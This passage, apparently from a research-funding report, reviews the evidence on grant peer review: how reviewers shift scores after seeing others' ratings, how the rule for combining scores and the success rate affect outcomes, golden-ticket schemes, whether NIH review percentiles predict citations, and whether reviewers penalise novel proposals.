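In a meeting, reviewers hear arguments, learn one another's scores and notice who holds which opinion. Two field experiments at a US medical school isolated the effect of seeing other reviewers' scores. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, in *Social Influence among Experts*, recruited 277 medical faculty to review 47 short proposals for using computation to solve health problems. Reviewers worked online and anonymously, and gave each proposal an overall score from 1 to 8. The researchers reported both experiments' results on scales where higher is better, the opposite of NIH's.

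After scoring a proposal, each reviewer saw a range of scores, such as 2–5, attributed to other reviewers. The researchers had invented these scores and always placed them entirely above or below the reviewer's own. The reviewer could then change their own score, but only the original scores affected the awards. Reviewers changed 47 per cent of their scores, usually by one point, and in all but one case they moved toward the invented scores. In a control group that saw only their own scores again, nobody changed a score.

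It made no difference whether the other reviewers supposedly came from the same discipline. However, the most highly cited tenth of reviewers changed their scores about 24 percentage points less often than the rest. Their original scores were no closer to the average of their colleagues' scores, so they were not evidently more accurate. Their opinions would still count for more in a group that exchanges scores.

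Reviewers lowered very good scores 64 per cent of the time but raised very bad scores only 24 per cent of the time. Teplitskiy and colleagues conclude that bad scores are "sticky", and that applicants therefore gain more by avoiding a bad score than by earning an excellent one.

The second experiment used a competition with more money at stake, offering five awards of up to $50,000. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, had 92 reviewers score 50 human microbiome proposals from 1 to 9. This time reviewers saw invented scores of 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, regardless of the score they had given. When the researchers combined the two experiments, they found that reviewers who saw worse scores than their own lowered theirs by an average of 0.76 points relative to reviewers who saw scores in line with their own, while those who saw better scores raised theirs by only 0.45.

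The reviewers' written explanations suggest why. One reviewer had given a proposal a 5, saw scores of 1–3, and lowered the score to 3, explaining that the applicants had not controlled for a factor that could distort their results. Reviewers seem to have looked again for flaws after seeing worse scores. Of their comments, 85 per cent concerned the proposal's merits, compared with 74 per cent after better scores. Reviewers who saw better scores were more likely to write that they were confident in their judgment or wanted to be consistent with others.

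This asymmetry is less certain than the main figures make it look. Reviewers who gave the top score can only see lower ones, and reviewers who gave the bottom score can only see higher ones. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of seeing lower scores with differences between enthusiastic and critical reviewers. Someone who gave a 1 may have found a fatal flaw that the others missed, which would be a good reason not to raise the score.

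For middling scores, where chance decided whether a reviewer saw better or worse scores, the difference nearly disappears. Lane and colleagues found that reviewers lowered their scores by 0.63 points after seeing worse ones and raised them by 0.56 after seeing better ones, a gap within the margin of error. The gap grew to 0.40 points when they compared each reviewer's reactions across several proposals, but that estimate is much less precise. In the first experiment alone, reviewers changed middling scores about equally often in both directions (48 and 50 per cent).

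If the asymmetry is real, it favors safe proposals because risky ones attract more extreme scores. Suppose a safe proposal receives 3, 3 and 3 on NIH's scale, where 1 is best, and a risky one receives 1, 3 and 5. Both average 3. After the reviewers see one another's scores, the safe proposal's scores stay the same, but the risky one's enthusiast moves 0.76 points toward the others and its critic moves 0.45. The risky proposal's scores are now 1.76, 3 and 4.55, which average 3.10, so the safe proposal wins. If the reviewers instead moved by the amounts reported for middling scores, the risky proposal's average would worsen only to 3.02, which would matter only if the two proposals were almost tied.

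Lane and colleagues also estimated how using the revised scores would have changed the winners. They looked at the 160 reviews in which the invented range happened to contain the real average of the other reviewers' scores. Reviewers lowered 40 of these scores and raised 14, and 40 per cent of the winning proposals would have lost their places. That probably overstates the effect on a normal competition, because the 160 reviews covered 72 proposals, or only about two each, so one changed score could easily alter the ranking. The researchers did not measure how risky or novel the proposals were, so the experiments show how panels could become conservative, but not that conservative proposals won.

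### Averages and champions

After any discussion, a funder has to turn the scores into a decision. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau finds that experimenters have largely neglected this step. Yet the winner can depend on which rule the funder uses to combine the scores, even when nobody disputes the scores themselves.

Suppose a funder has money for one of two proposals, which three reviewers score on NIH's scale.

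| Proposal | Scores | Average | Median | Has a reviewer who gave a 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 1, 1, 6 | 2.67 | 1 | Yes |
| Solid | 2, 2, 3 | 2.33 | 2 | No |

Under averaging, the solid proposal wins, although two of the three reviewers gave the bold one the best possible score. The bold proposal loses because the third reviewer gave it a 6. A 5 would have produced a tie, and a 4 would have put the bold proposal ahead. The bold proposal wins if the funder uses the median, or if it accepts any proposal with one strong supporter, or champion.

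Which rule is better depends on why the reviewers disagree. If they are all estimating the same quality and their errors are random, the two 1s are probably too generous and the 6 too harsh. The average is then the best guess, as it would be for several readings from an imprecise thermometer.

The reviewers may instead disagree about whether a risky idea will work. Suppose projects deserving scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 would produce 100, 40, 20 and 0 units of benefit. If each reviewer is equally likely to be right, the bold proposal has an expected value of (100 + 100 + 0)/3, or 67, and the solid one (40 + 40 + 20)/3, or 33. Averaging the scores gives the wrong answer because the scale treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 5 to 6, while the benefits are concentrated among the very best projects. A funder could correct this without a champion rule by asking reviewers to estimate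 each project's value and averaging those estimates.

*Choose Your Moments* suggests that averaging scores is one reason science agencies seem conservative, because novel ideas are less likely to earn consistently high ratings. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, found that reviewers' scores for mock summaries did vary more when the risks were greater, and that a proposal's risks predicted its scores better than its strengths did.

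Funders can also allocate money without using a single average score. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process, each evaluator states the value of funding every applicant, and an algorithm divides the money.

### How low success rates give critics a veto

When a funder can support fewer proposals, each needs a better average score to win, and one bad review is more likely to rule it out. The next table shows the worst score a third reviewer can give a proposal that still gets funded.

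| Average needed to win | If the other two give 1 and 1 | If the other two give 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 or better | 7 | 5 |
| 2.5 or better | 5 | 3 |
| 2.0 or better | 4 | 2 |

At a cutoff of 2.0, a proposal that two reviewers consider very strong will fail if the third gives it a 3, which is still a good score on NIH's scale. Averaging then works almost like requiring every reviewer to be enthusiastic.

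The same effect can be calculated for actual success rates if we assume that scores follow a normal distribution, that a single reviewer's score has a reliability of 0.34, as in the full sample of NIH applications, and that the funder supports the proposals with the best average of three scores. If two reviewers each place a proposal 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, roughly the top 7 per cent of scores, almost no third score could make it fail when the funder supports half of all proposals. With a success rate of 20 per cent, it fails if the third score is in the bottom 13 per cent. With a success rate of 13 per cent, about what NIH had in 2025, it fails if the third score is in the bottom 32 per cent. The drop in the success rate from 20 to 13 per cent therefore more than doubles the chance that a randomly chosen third score would make the proposal fail.

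Real funding decisions similarly depend on the choice of reviewers. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites an Australian analysis by Graves and colleagues (2011), who repeatedly redrew the reviewers' scores for 2,705 applications. Of the 620 that had won funding, 59 per cent would have been rejected in some of the draws. Only 9 per cent of all applications won funding in every draw.

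### Golden tickets

Some funders have responded by letting one reviewer override the rest. Since 2017 Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given each reviewer in its Villum Experiment program a vote that guarantees funding for one proposal per round. NSF described a similar "golden ticket" in 2023 and proposed trials in its budget request for fiscal year 2027. Reviewers would have many chances to use a golden ticket. Wang notes that in data from a Swiss funding call, 53 of 239 rejected proposals had at least one reviewer who rated them above the funding line.

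The published study of Villum's program relies on interviews and surveys about risk, and does not establish whether the tickets lead to better projects being chosen. Wang looked for an answer in conference reviews. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference, publishes its reviewers' scores even for papers it rejects. Wang used 10,625 papers rejected from 2017 to 2024 to study which ones the conference should have added if it had had more room.

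The test gave each selection rule the same number of extra places, equal to 10 per cent of the papers accepted that year, and compared how often other researchers cited the chosen papers over the next two years. One rule imitated a golden ticket by favouring papers with "minority support", meaning a large gap between a paper's best and second-best scores, after adjusting for its average score and number of reviewers. The table shows the difference in citation percentile between each rule's papers and papers chosen by lottery.

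| Rule | Difference from lottery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best average score | +6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement, in either direction | +1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Minority support | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Papers with the best averages ended up 7.75 percentile points above those with minority support. A second test compared 698 pairs of rejected papers from the same year with the same average score. In each pair, only one paper had a reviewer who scored it high enough for acceptance. Their citations differed by 0.17 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 2.8. So once the average was known, one reviewer's high score added no detectable information about future citations.

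This is good evidence against treating an isolated high score as a sign of hidden merit, but weaker evidence against golden tickets. The minority-support rule removes whatever the enthusiast's score has in common with the average. Real tickets involve no such adjustment, and a reviewer might well use one on a paper that the others also liked somewhat. Ranking papers by their highest score, which is also a kind of champion rule, did nearly as well as ranking them by their average. Reviewers with only one ticket might also save it for a case where they know something that isn't reflected in their scores.

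The average citation percentile could also miss the benefit that supporters of golden tickets hope for, because a rule could find a few exceptional projects without changing the average. Conference papers describe finished work, so their reviewers, unlike grant reviewers, do not have to guess whether a risky project will succeed. Wang could trace later citations for only about 70 per cent of the rejected papers.

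The general argument against champion rules starts from the noise in reviewers' scores. Suppose a mediocre proposal has a 10 per cent chance of a top score from any one reviewer, and an excellent proposal has a 30 per cent chance. With three independent reviewers, the chances of at least one top score are 27 and 66 per cent. With ten, they are 65 and 97 per cent. Adding reviewers makes an average more accurate but makes having a champion less informative, because with enough reviewers almost any proposal will have one. Giving each reviewer only one ticket limits the number of awards, but the number of tickets still grows with the number of reviewers.

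A champion rule would also do little to help novel proposals if reviewers disagree just as often about conventional ones. Wang cites a study of 49 journals in which reviewers disagreed to about the same extent at every level of novelty. Journal reviewers judge completed research, so the pattern could differ for proposals.

Another option is to let someone who has read all the reviews decide. At ARPA-E, a US agency for energy research, program directors choose the projects. Goldstein and Kearney (2024) found that the directors favored proposals that divided reviewers, and that this did not significantly harm the projects' short-term performance. Unlike an average or a golden ticket, this discretion lets the decision depend on whether a critic found a fatal flaw or merely disliked the approach.

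A golden ticket can only help a proposal that at least one reviewer likes. If all the reviewers reject the proposal's starting assumption for the same reason, none of them will use a ticket on it.

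## Whether review scores predict what research achieves

Reviewers who often disagree could still choose well on average, because the mean of several noisy scores may hold some information about a project's prospects. Researchers usually test this by comparing the review scores of funded projects with the papers, citations and patents that followed over the next several years.

### The largest test

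Li and Agha's *Big names or big ideas* (2015) covers 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded from 1980 to 2008. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* reprints the paper with explanatory notes. For each grant, Li and Agha counted the papers that acknowledged it within five years, the citations to those papers up to 2013, and the patents that acknowledged the grant or cited its papers. The average review percentile (lower is better) was 14.2, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. Output varied far more, with a median of 116 citations per grant, a mean of 291 and a standard deviation of 574.

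Review scores could predict citations even if reviewers judged proposals badly. If scientists at famous universities write more cited papers, a panel could look accurate by favoring those universities without reading the applications. Li and Agha therefore tested whether scores still predicted output among applicants with similar records. The table shows how much lower output was when a score was one standard deviation worse.

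| What the comparison holds constant | Publications | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −14.6% | −18.6% |
| Study section, year and NIH institute | −8.8% | −19.6% |
| Also the applicant's past papers and citations | −7.4% | −15.2% |
| Also degrees, experience, past grants, institution, gender and ethnicity | −7.3% | −14.8% |

The applicant's publication record accounts for about a quarter of the link between review scores and citations, and other facts about the applicant account for almost none of it. Reviewers apparently learn something from an application that isn't in a CV. They might also know things about the applicant that aren't in any database, such as an important result the applicant's lab has presented at conferences but not yet published.

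The link was stronger for exceptional work. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 22 per cent fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1 per cent and 14 per cent fewer patents. Grants near percentile 0 produced on average about 0.05 more of these highly cited papers than grants near the 10th percentile, as many as the average grant produced in total. The difference between the 20th and 30th percentiles was only 0.0004.

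Li and Agha take this as evidence against the complaint that panels pass over risky projects with great potential. They acknowledge that they could not examine rejected applications, but think it unlikely that NIH systematically rejects the best ideas, because among the grants it funds, those with better scores produce more exceptional papers. Their inference holds only if rejected proposals follow the same pattern. A panel could rank conventional proposals well and still reject unconventional ones, which would be missing from the data.

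### The same grants, the opposite conclusion

A year later Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants in this dataset with a percentile of 20 or better. They argued that the full sample included many grants with scores too poor to win funding today. Among these 102,740 grants, percentiles explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in output. If we pick one grant at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant has the better percentile 54 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of 0, the best possible, 17 per cent produced no citations at all. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the top 20 per cent of applications, and the funder could then choose among them by lottery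 or according to its priorities.

The two analyses draw different conclusions from similar numbers. In Li and Agha's first comparison, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 18.6 per cent fewer citations, or about 54 fewer citations at the mean of 291. Since citations had a standard deviation of 574, the correlation is roughly 54/574, or 0.09. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in citations that scores explain, about 0.9 per cent, which is close to the 0.8 per cent that Fang and colleagues report.

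A correlation of 0.09 is more useful to a large funder than to a single applicant. In Fang's data, each one-point improvement in percentile was associated with 9.6 more citations. If NIH could afford only half of these grants, choosing the best-scored half instead of holding a lottery would improve the average percentile from about 10 to about 5. That would bring about 48 more citations per grant, or a sixth of Li and Agha's mean. A funder with thousands of grants might well want that gain. But an applicant who just misses the cutoff has almost no reason to believe that their project would have done worse than the one just above it.

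Trends over time can explain little of this weak link between scores and citations, because the link did not shrink when Li and Agha compared only grants from the same year and study section. Fang and colleagues suspect that such trends make the link partly spurious. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while funding cutoffs became stricter, so recent grants tend to have both better scores and more citations.

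*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) suggests that, taken together, the two studies show that panels can recognise the top 2 per cent of applications and the weak ones, but cannot rank those between the 2nd and 20th percentiles, where most cutoffs fall. Even the panels' success in identifying the top 2 per cent might reflect fame, if well-known scientists get both the best scores and more citations for the same work.

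The evidence that scores predict nothing between the 2nd and 20th percentiles is weak. The 54 per cent figure covers the whole range from 0 to 20. Fang and colleagues also found no significant difference between neighbouring percentiles from 3 upward, but each percentile contains only about 4,900 grants. With a standard deviation of 574, the difference between two such groups has a standard error of about 12 citations, which is larger than the 9.6-citation difference they would have needed to detect.

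It is more plausible that reviewers are better at telling strong proposals from weak ones than at ranking the strong ones. Range restriction alone would produce this pattern. If scores are normally distributed and the link between scores and results is just as strong among rejected applications, a correlation of 0.09 within the top-scoring fifth corresponds to about 0.20 across all applications.

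Results from NIH's heart, lung and blood institute also fit this pattern. *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (Lauer and colleagues, 2015) followed 6,873 of its grants, which led to 62,468 articles. Of these, 22 per cent were among the most-cited tenth for their topic and year, more than twice the share expected by chance. Yet review percentiles were barely better than a coin toss (52 per cent, according to Wang) at identifying which grants would produce such an article. The institute may have chosen a good group of projects without being able to rank them, or its money may have made ordinary projects good.

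### What happens below the cutoff

Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, argue that correlations among funded grants are not a valid test of peer review. The few applications that institutes fund despite weaker scores are not typical of applications with those scores, because staff had some special reason to choose them. For example, among the 1 per cent of grants in Li and Agha's data with percentiles worse than 50, those with worse scores received more citations.

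Institutes also negotiate with applicants to fix problems that reviewers found. Suppose reviewers give a trial a poor score because it has no control group, and the applicant adds one before the grant begins. If the trial then succeeds, the score looks mistaken even though the reviewers' criticism was right.

Following rejected projects would avoid some of these problems, but a funded project may produce more papers than a rejected one simply because it could pay for staff. Researchers therefore look for cases in which projects below the cutoff also received money.

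The American economic stimulus of 2009 was such a case. It gave NIH an extra $10.4 billion, and NIH used part of this to fund applications that had received good scores but missed the cutoff, including 3,869 projects in 2009. *Project Selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2014) compared them with projects from the regular budget. Per dollar, the stimulus projects' publications had 13.8 per cent less citation impact, and the projects were 2.2 percentage points less likely to produce an article in the most-cited 5 per cent, but no more likely to produce nothing.

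This suggests that the cutoff separated somewhat better projects from somewhat worse ones. But the differences almost disappeared when Park and colleagues controlled for factors such as team size, recent grant money and the institution's record of winning grants. NIH may have used these factors as signs of quality, in which case its panels added less than Li and Agha's results imply. NIH also had to spend the stimulus money quickly, so the projects may have achieved less than they otherwise would have.

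Wang describes a smaller study of the same event by Danthi and colleagues (2015). It found no clear difference in citation impact per dollar between 165 stimulus grants at the heart institute and 458 grants above its cutoff. That doesn't contradict Park's result. If citations varied as widely as in Li and Agha's sample, a comparison of two groups that small would have a margin of error of about 35 per cent, too wide to detect a difference of 14 per cent.

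Other researchers have compared applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff. Early work suggested that young scientists who narrowly missed a grant went on to write more highly cited papers than those who narrowly won one. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, tested this with 109,624 applications to 14 programs at six funders in Europe and North America. They found the same advantage for narrow losers, but only among people who later applied again. Among all 1,699 applicants near the cutoff, winners and losers had very similar citation rates before and after the decision.

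Traag and colleagues think rejection appears to help because of who gives up. If rejected scientists with few citations tend not to reapply, those who reapply will look better than the winners, even if rejection improved nobody's work. A referee whose report appears alongside *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* says the advantage seems to come from only one of the six funders. The results give no reason to think that a cutoff separates better scientists from worse ones.

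They also show why later grants are a poor measure of success. Among applicants of average estimated quality, 36 per cent of early-grant winners had applied for a later grant within five years, compared with 29 per cent of those who did not win. A funder that took later grants as proof of good selection would partly be measuring the effects of its own decisions.

Conference papers are already finished when reviewers see them, but they allow a more direct test because authors can publish rejected papers elsewhere. Wang followed rejected papers and found that filling extra places by average score beat filling them by lottery. The advantage was largest, at 10.7 percentile points, when the extra places equalled only 1 per cent of the accepted papers.

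### Proposals that divide reviewers

Some funders hope that reviewer disagreement marks projects with a small chance of a very large payoff. Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018), in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, tested this on 227 biomedical projects chosen from 2,063 applications between 1999 and 2006. The projects had a median of ten reviewers each.

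Projects with the best average scores received about twice the average number of citations for papers of their age. Disagreement among reviewers did not predict citations, whether measured by the standard deviation of the scores or by the gap between the best and worst. Citations also did not vary more among the projects that divided reviewers, as they would if these were gambles with occasional big wins.

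But the sample contains only one kind of disagreement, in which a few reviewers scored a proposal lower than the rest did. The standard deviation of a funded project's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with its worst score and only 0.05 with its best. When 11 per cent of applications succeed, a proposal that only one reviewer scores well is not funded. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that such proposals are missing, so their result shows only that one critic's objection was not a sign of hidden promise.

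Wang's data include rejected papers that one reviewer scored highly, and a lone high score didn't indicate hidden merit there either. Disagreement in either direction may be slightly more informative. Selecting the papers with the most varied scores beat a lottery by 3.6 percentile points when Wang counted citations over three years, a clearer advantage than over two years. Wang also cites Xie and colleagues (2024), who found that papers with less consistent scores at the same conference received more citations. In Wang's data, though, the average score was still a better guide than disagreement.

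*The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014), an earlier analysis of the same 227 biomedical projects, shows that average citations rise as review scores improve, but not that a score predicts much about a single project. It reports that scores explained 44 per cent of the variation in citations, compared with about 1 per cent in the NIH data. However, the analysis first averaged the citations of all projects with the same score, which left only 21 points to fit. Averaging removes most of the differences between projects with equal scores, and those differences are what make a single project hard to predict.

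Gallo and colleagues also found that 30 per cent of the projects accounted for 89 per cent of the citations. When results are this uneven, a few projects can determine how good a funder's choices look, so a small program's reviewers may appear excellent or terrible largely by luck.

### Choosing a measure of success

Most of these studies judge research by its citations, which Guthrie and colleagues regard as only a proxy for academic performance. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), a study of papers close to a conference's acceptance line, warns that prestige can raise citations by giving authors more visibility, better networks and more resources. If reviewers also favor prestigious authors, their scores will predict citations even when the reviewers misjudge the work.

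Popular topics can produce the same illusion. Suppose 200 scientists work on one approach to a disease and 20 on another, and the two approaches are equally promising. Papers on the first will usually receive more citations because more people can cite them. A panel drawn from the same community will also contain more supporters of the first approach, so its scores will correlate with citations. If the panel rejects the second approach, nobody will write the papers that could have shown that approach's value.

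Patents offer a partial check, because most patents that cite NIH-funded research belong to private firms, whose interests differ from those of academic reviewers. The 14 per cent fall in patents that Li and Agha found is therefore some evidence that panels recognise more than academic popularity. Ideally, Li and Agha would have measured patients' health and survival, but such measures are difficult to construct. Fang and Casadevall concede in *Research Funding* (2016) that there is no simple answer to what research should produce, and they judge panels by publications and citations because these are measurable.

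The difficulty is greater in AI alignment because researchers disagree about the problem itself. A paper that interpretability researchers consider a breakthrough may seem irrelevant to someone who doubts that people can understand a network's internal computations. Citations would then partly measure how many people work on each agenda, so a funder that judged its reviewers by how often the work they supported was cited would reward them for backing the largest agendas.

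One remedy is to choose the measures before seeing any results. *Bias at the Borderline* specified five outcomes in advance and treated two of them, including citations, as the most defensible. It counts a finding on one of the other three as robust only if one of those two supports it. An alignment funder could ask applicants and reviewers to write down in advance what results would count as success, including one that a skeptic of the agenda would accept. This would make it harder to call every funded project a success afterwards, though it would not settle which agenda is right.

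The number of grants is a harder constraint. A funder would need results from about 970 grants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.09, which would take 19 years at 50 grants a year. If it funded proposals at random across the whole range of scores, and the correlation across that range were 0.20, about 200 grants would be enough, but it would be paying for many proposals that its reviewers had advised against.

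A small field is therefore unlikely to learn soon from its own results whether its reviewers choose well. But it can keep the records a later test would need, including individual scores and what happened to rejected applicants. Barnett and colleagues could no longer find the range of scores for 32 of the 227 projects they studied. A funder can also run other tests without outcome data, such as having several groups score the same proposals, or changing one feature of a proposal to see whether its scores change.

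## Whether reviewers mark down novel proposals

To test whether reviewers penalize novelty, researchers measure the novelty of real proposals, or of the people who submit them, and try to compare ones that are otherwise alike. Nobody can write two proposals that differ only in how far they depart from existing work, because a newer idea usually also means different methods, less preliminary evidence and a different chance of success. The results depend a good deal on how researchers measure novelty and how they make the comparison.

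### Measuring novelty

Most measures of novelty treat a new idea as a new combination of old ones. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) looked for new combinations of keywords. A professional librarian gave each proposal in the experiment about 12 terms from the US National Library of Medicine's standard vocabulary, and the researchers checked every pair of terms against roughly 21 million published articles. A proposal's novelty was the share of its pairs that had never appeared together in those articles. Twelve terms make 66 pairs, so a proposal with six new pairs would have a novelty of 9 per cent.

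This measure misses new ideas that use familiar terms. A proposal to show that a well-known hormone has the opposite effect to the one described in textbooks might contain no new pairs. The measure also misses techniques too recent to have their own keywords. A pointless pairing of a rare disease with an unrelated technique, however, would count as highly novel.

Other researchers measure novelty by the journals a paper cites. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, count a paper as novel if its reference list pairs two journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and as more novel if those journals belong to distant literatures. A related measure, atypicality, ranks papers by how rare their journal pairs are, whether or not the pairs are new. The two measures often identify different applicants. In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*,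 Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022) found that among applicants to a European funder, having a highly novel paper and having a highly atypical one correlated at only 0.20. Neither measure can detect an original argument that draws on a single literature.

A third approach measures novelty by the age of the ideas a paper uses. *Does the NIH Fund Edge Science?* (Packalen and Bhattacharya, 2018) examines whether biomedical papers build on recent advances. This measure captures scientists who take up new ideas early. But it also counts a fashionable technique as novel even if hundreds of laboratories adopt it at once, and it misses work that revives a neglected idea from forty years ago.

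Reviewers can also rate novelty themselves, and they may recognise a new theory that uses old vocabulary. But Forscher and colleagues found that reviewers agreed particularly poorly about innovation, and Marie Curie reviewers tended to give a proposal similar scores on every criterion. A reviewer who dislikes a proposal may therefore call it unoriginal. Proposals rated as novel would then tend to score well, even if reviewers were penalising real novelty.

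### A randomised review at a medical school

Boudreau and his colleagues ran their experiment inside a real competition at a US medical school, which invited ideas for research on an endocrine disease. The competition received 150 proposals of about six pages, each by a single researcher. The 12 best won $2,500 each, and their ideas were the basis for a second round with $1 million in seed grants.

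The 142 evaluators were senior and junior faculty at the school. About a third had published on the disease, a third had only co-authored papers with someone who had, and a third had done neither. Each scored 15 randomly chosen proposals for likely impact, from 1 to 10 (best). This gave 2,130 scores, or about 14 per proposal. Evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them, and applicants didn't know who their evaluators were.

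The experiment's better-supported finding is that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. Boudreau and colleagues measured this intellectual distance by comparing the keywords of each evaluator's publications with those of the proposal. Scores were 1.1 points higher for the most distant pairs than for the closest, and evaluators who had never published on the disease gave a further 0.36 points. In the strictest comparison, which adjusted for each evaluator's severity and each proposal's overall standing, the effect of distance was 0.86 points. Because proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, the researchers can treat distance as a cause of the difference in scores.

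The researchers think experts are harsher because they notice more flaws. Any medical scientist can see why a cure would be valuable, but it may take someone who has used the proposed method to see why that method will fail. Professional rivalry could also explain the harshness. If rivalry were the cause, evaluators should have been hardest on proposals that were both novel and close to their own work. The researchers found no such pattern, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect.

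An effect of this size could change which proposals win. If one proposal's reviewers are at the 10th percentile of distance and an equally good rival's are at the 60th, the rival scores about 0.43 points higher. Proposals' average scores had a standard deviation of 1.44, so that advantage would move a proposal in the middle of the ranking up about 12 percentile points, or 18 places out of 150.

Boudreau and his colleagues also ranked the proposals using only the closest evaluator's score, which moved them an average of 32 places from their original rank. Noise alone could explain a shift that large. The scores imply an ICC of about 0.26 for one reviewer, the same as in Austria, and at that level of reliability, ranking by one randomly chosen evaluator would also move proposals about 32 places.

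Highly novel proposals scored lower. Mild novelty raised scores slightly, and the most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the penalty. The researchers estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel, after adjusting for topic, the applicant's publication record and features such as the number of references.

The evidence that reviewers mark down novel proposals is weaker, because nobody can assign novelty at random. Estimates from the experiment also vary widely with the method of analysis. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), an earlier working paper on the same data, found that a one-standard-deviation increase in novelty lowered a proposal's score by 0.24 points, equivalent to about 7 places out of 150. The table converts the main estimates from both papers to the same unit.

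| Analysis | Points lost per standard deviation of novelty |
|---|---|
| 2016, no adjustments | 0.07 |
| 2012, no adjustments | 0.17 |
| 2012, adjusted for number of keywords and evaluator | 0.24 |
| 2012, same adjustments, only the school's own university | 0.37 |
| 2016, full adjustments, only the school's own university | 0.77 |

The smallest estimate is too close to zero to distinguish from no effect. Evaluators gave novel proposals almost the same scores as others, by the measure in the published paper. A clear penalty appears only after adjustment, but it could still be real. For example, if stronger researchers tend to submit more novel proposals, equal scores would mean that reviewers had marked those proposals down.

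Boudreau and his colleagues defend the adjusted estimate in two ways. Adding more adjustments generally made the penalty larger. If novel proposals scored lower because they were worse in ways the adjustments capture, the penalty should have shrunk. The adjustments also explained nearly as much of the variation in scores as a model with a separate term for every proposal, so any hidden differences in quality seem to have been small.

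This second argument is less reassuring than it sounds because the full adjustments were possible only for applicants from the school's own university. They account for 689 of the 2,130 pairs, which is only around 50 proposals at about 14 evaluators each. Novelty varies only between proposals, and with so few of them, adjusting for topics, publication records and several features of the text can fit the scores closely even if some of those factors are unrelated to quality. The experiment is reasonable evidence that evaluators marked down the most novel proposals, but poor evidence about by how much.

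Evaluators disagreed no more about the novel proposals than about the others. But Gallo and Schmaling found that scores varied more when a mock proposal's risks were greater, so novelty and visible risk may affect reviewers differently.

### Novel applicants at real funders

The European Union founded the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 to support "high-risk/high-gain" research, and the ERC reminds its panels of that mission. Veugelers and her colleagues studied 8,717 applications from 2007 to 2013. They could not read the proposals, so they checked whether each applicant had, in the previous five years, published a paper among the most novel 1 per cent in its field. About 14 per cent of applicants had.

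Overall success rates showed no strong penalty for applicants who had written highly novel papers. A penalty appeared only when the researchers compared applicants who were similar in number of publications and in other respects. Someone with 60 papers has had more chances to write a highly novel one than someone with 10, and is also more likely to win a grant. In a simple comparison, the advantage of having published more can therefore offset a penalty for novelty and hide it.

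The next table converts their estimates into chances of success for applicants who are otherwise alike. The baseline is an assumed 10 per cent chance for an applicant with neither a highly novel nor a highly cited paper. "Highly cited" means among the most-cited 1 per cent.

| Applicant's recent papers | Chance of a grant |
|---|---|
| Neither highly novel nor highly cited | 10% |
| Highly novel only | 7% |
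| Highly cited only | 20% |
| Both | 15% |

Even among highly cited applicants, those with a highly novel paper did worse. The penalty was larger for early-career applicants. A later version of the study, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025), also finds a larger penalty for applicants outside the top host institutions. The penalty shrank when the researchers used atypicality as the measure instead, or when they counted the most novel 5 per cent of papers rather than the top 1 per cent. As in the medical school experiment, reviewers seem to have penalized extreme novelty much more than moderate novelty.

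Researchers who have published novel work do not always propose novel work, however, and ERC panels may have reacted to something else in their records, such as the prestige of the journals. In the first stage of review, a panel reads 100 to 200 short proposals with CVs and may use journal prestige as a shortcut. According to Social Science Space, highly novel papers appear in journals with an impact factor (a measure of average citations) 18 per cent lower than that of journals publishing comparable papers. A panel that favoured prestigious journals would therefore mark down researchers with novel work even if it had no opinion about novelty. Veugelers and colleagues adjusted for whether applicants had a very highly cited paper, but not for the journals in which they had published.

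*Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin, 2021) adjusted for journal impact factors and average citations and still found a penalty for novelty. It examined 255 team applications to SINERGIA, a Swiss program for collaborative breakthrough research, which funded 45 per cent of them. A scientist counted as novel if one of their papers from the previous three years had cited a new pairing of journals that at least 20 later papers reused within five years.

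Applications led by a novel scientist received grades 0.70 points lower on a six-point scale, and were 31 percentage points less likely to win after adjustment. Without adjustment, about 29 per cent of them won, compared with 47 per cent of the others. But only about 35 applications had such a leader, so a few different decisions would have changed the result considerably. The committee also rated some novel teams highly. On average, novel scientists made up 24 per cent of a team with the worst grade and 22 per cent of a team with the best, but only 11 to 13 per cent of a team with a grade of 3 to 5.

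Veugelers and her colleagues summarise similar evidence from other countries. In France, Carayol and Lanoë (2018) found that researchers with a record of novel work applied more often to programs for new areas but were no more likely to win. In Australia, Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016) found that, among more than 18,000 proposals, those combining more distant fields were less likely to succeed. The Australian result is only indirect evidence of a novelty penalty, because a project that spans several fields may be conventional in each of them, or may be harder to carry out.

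### Evidence that novelty helps

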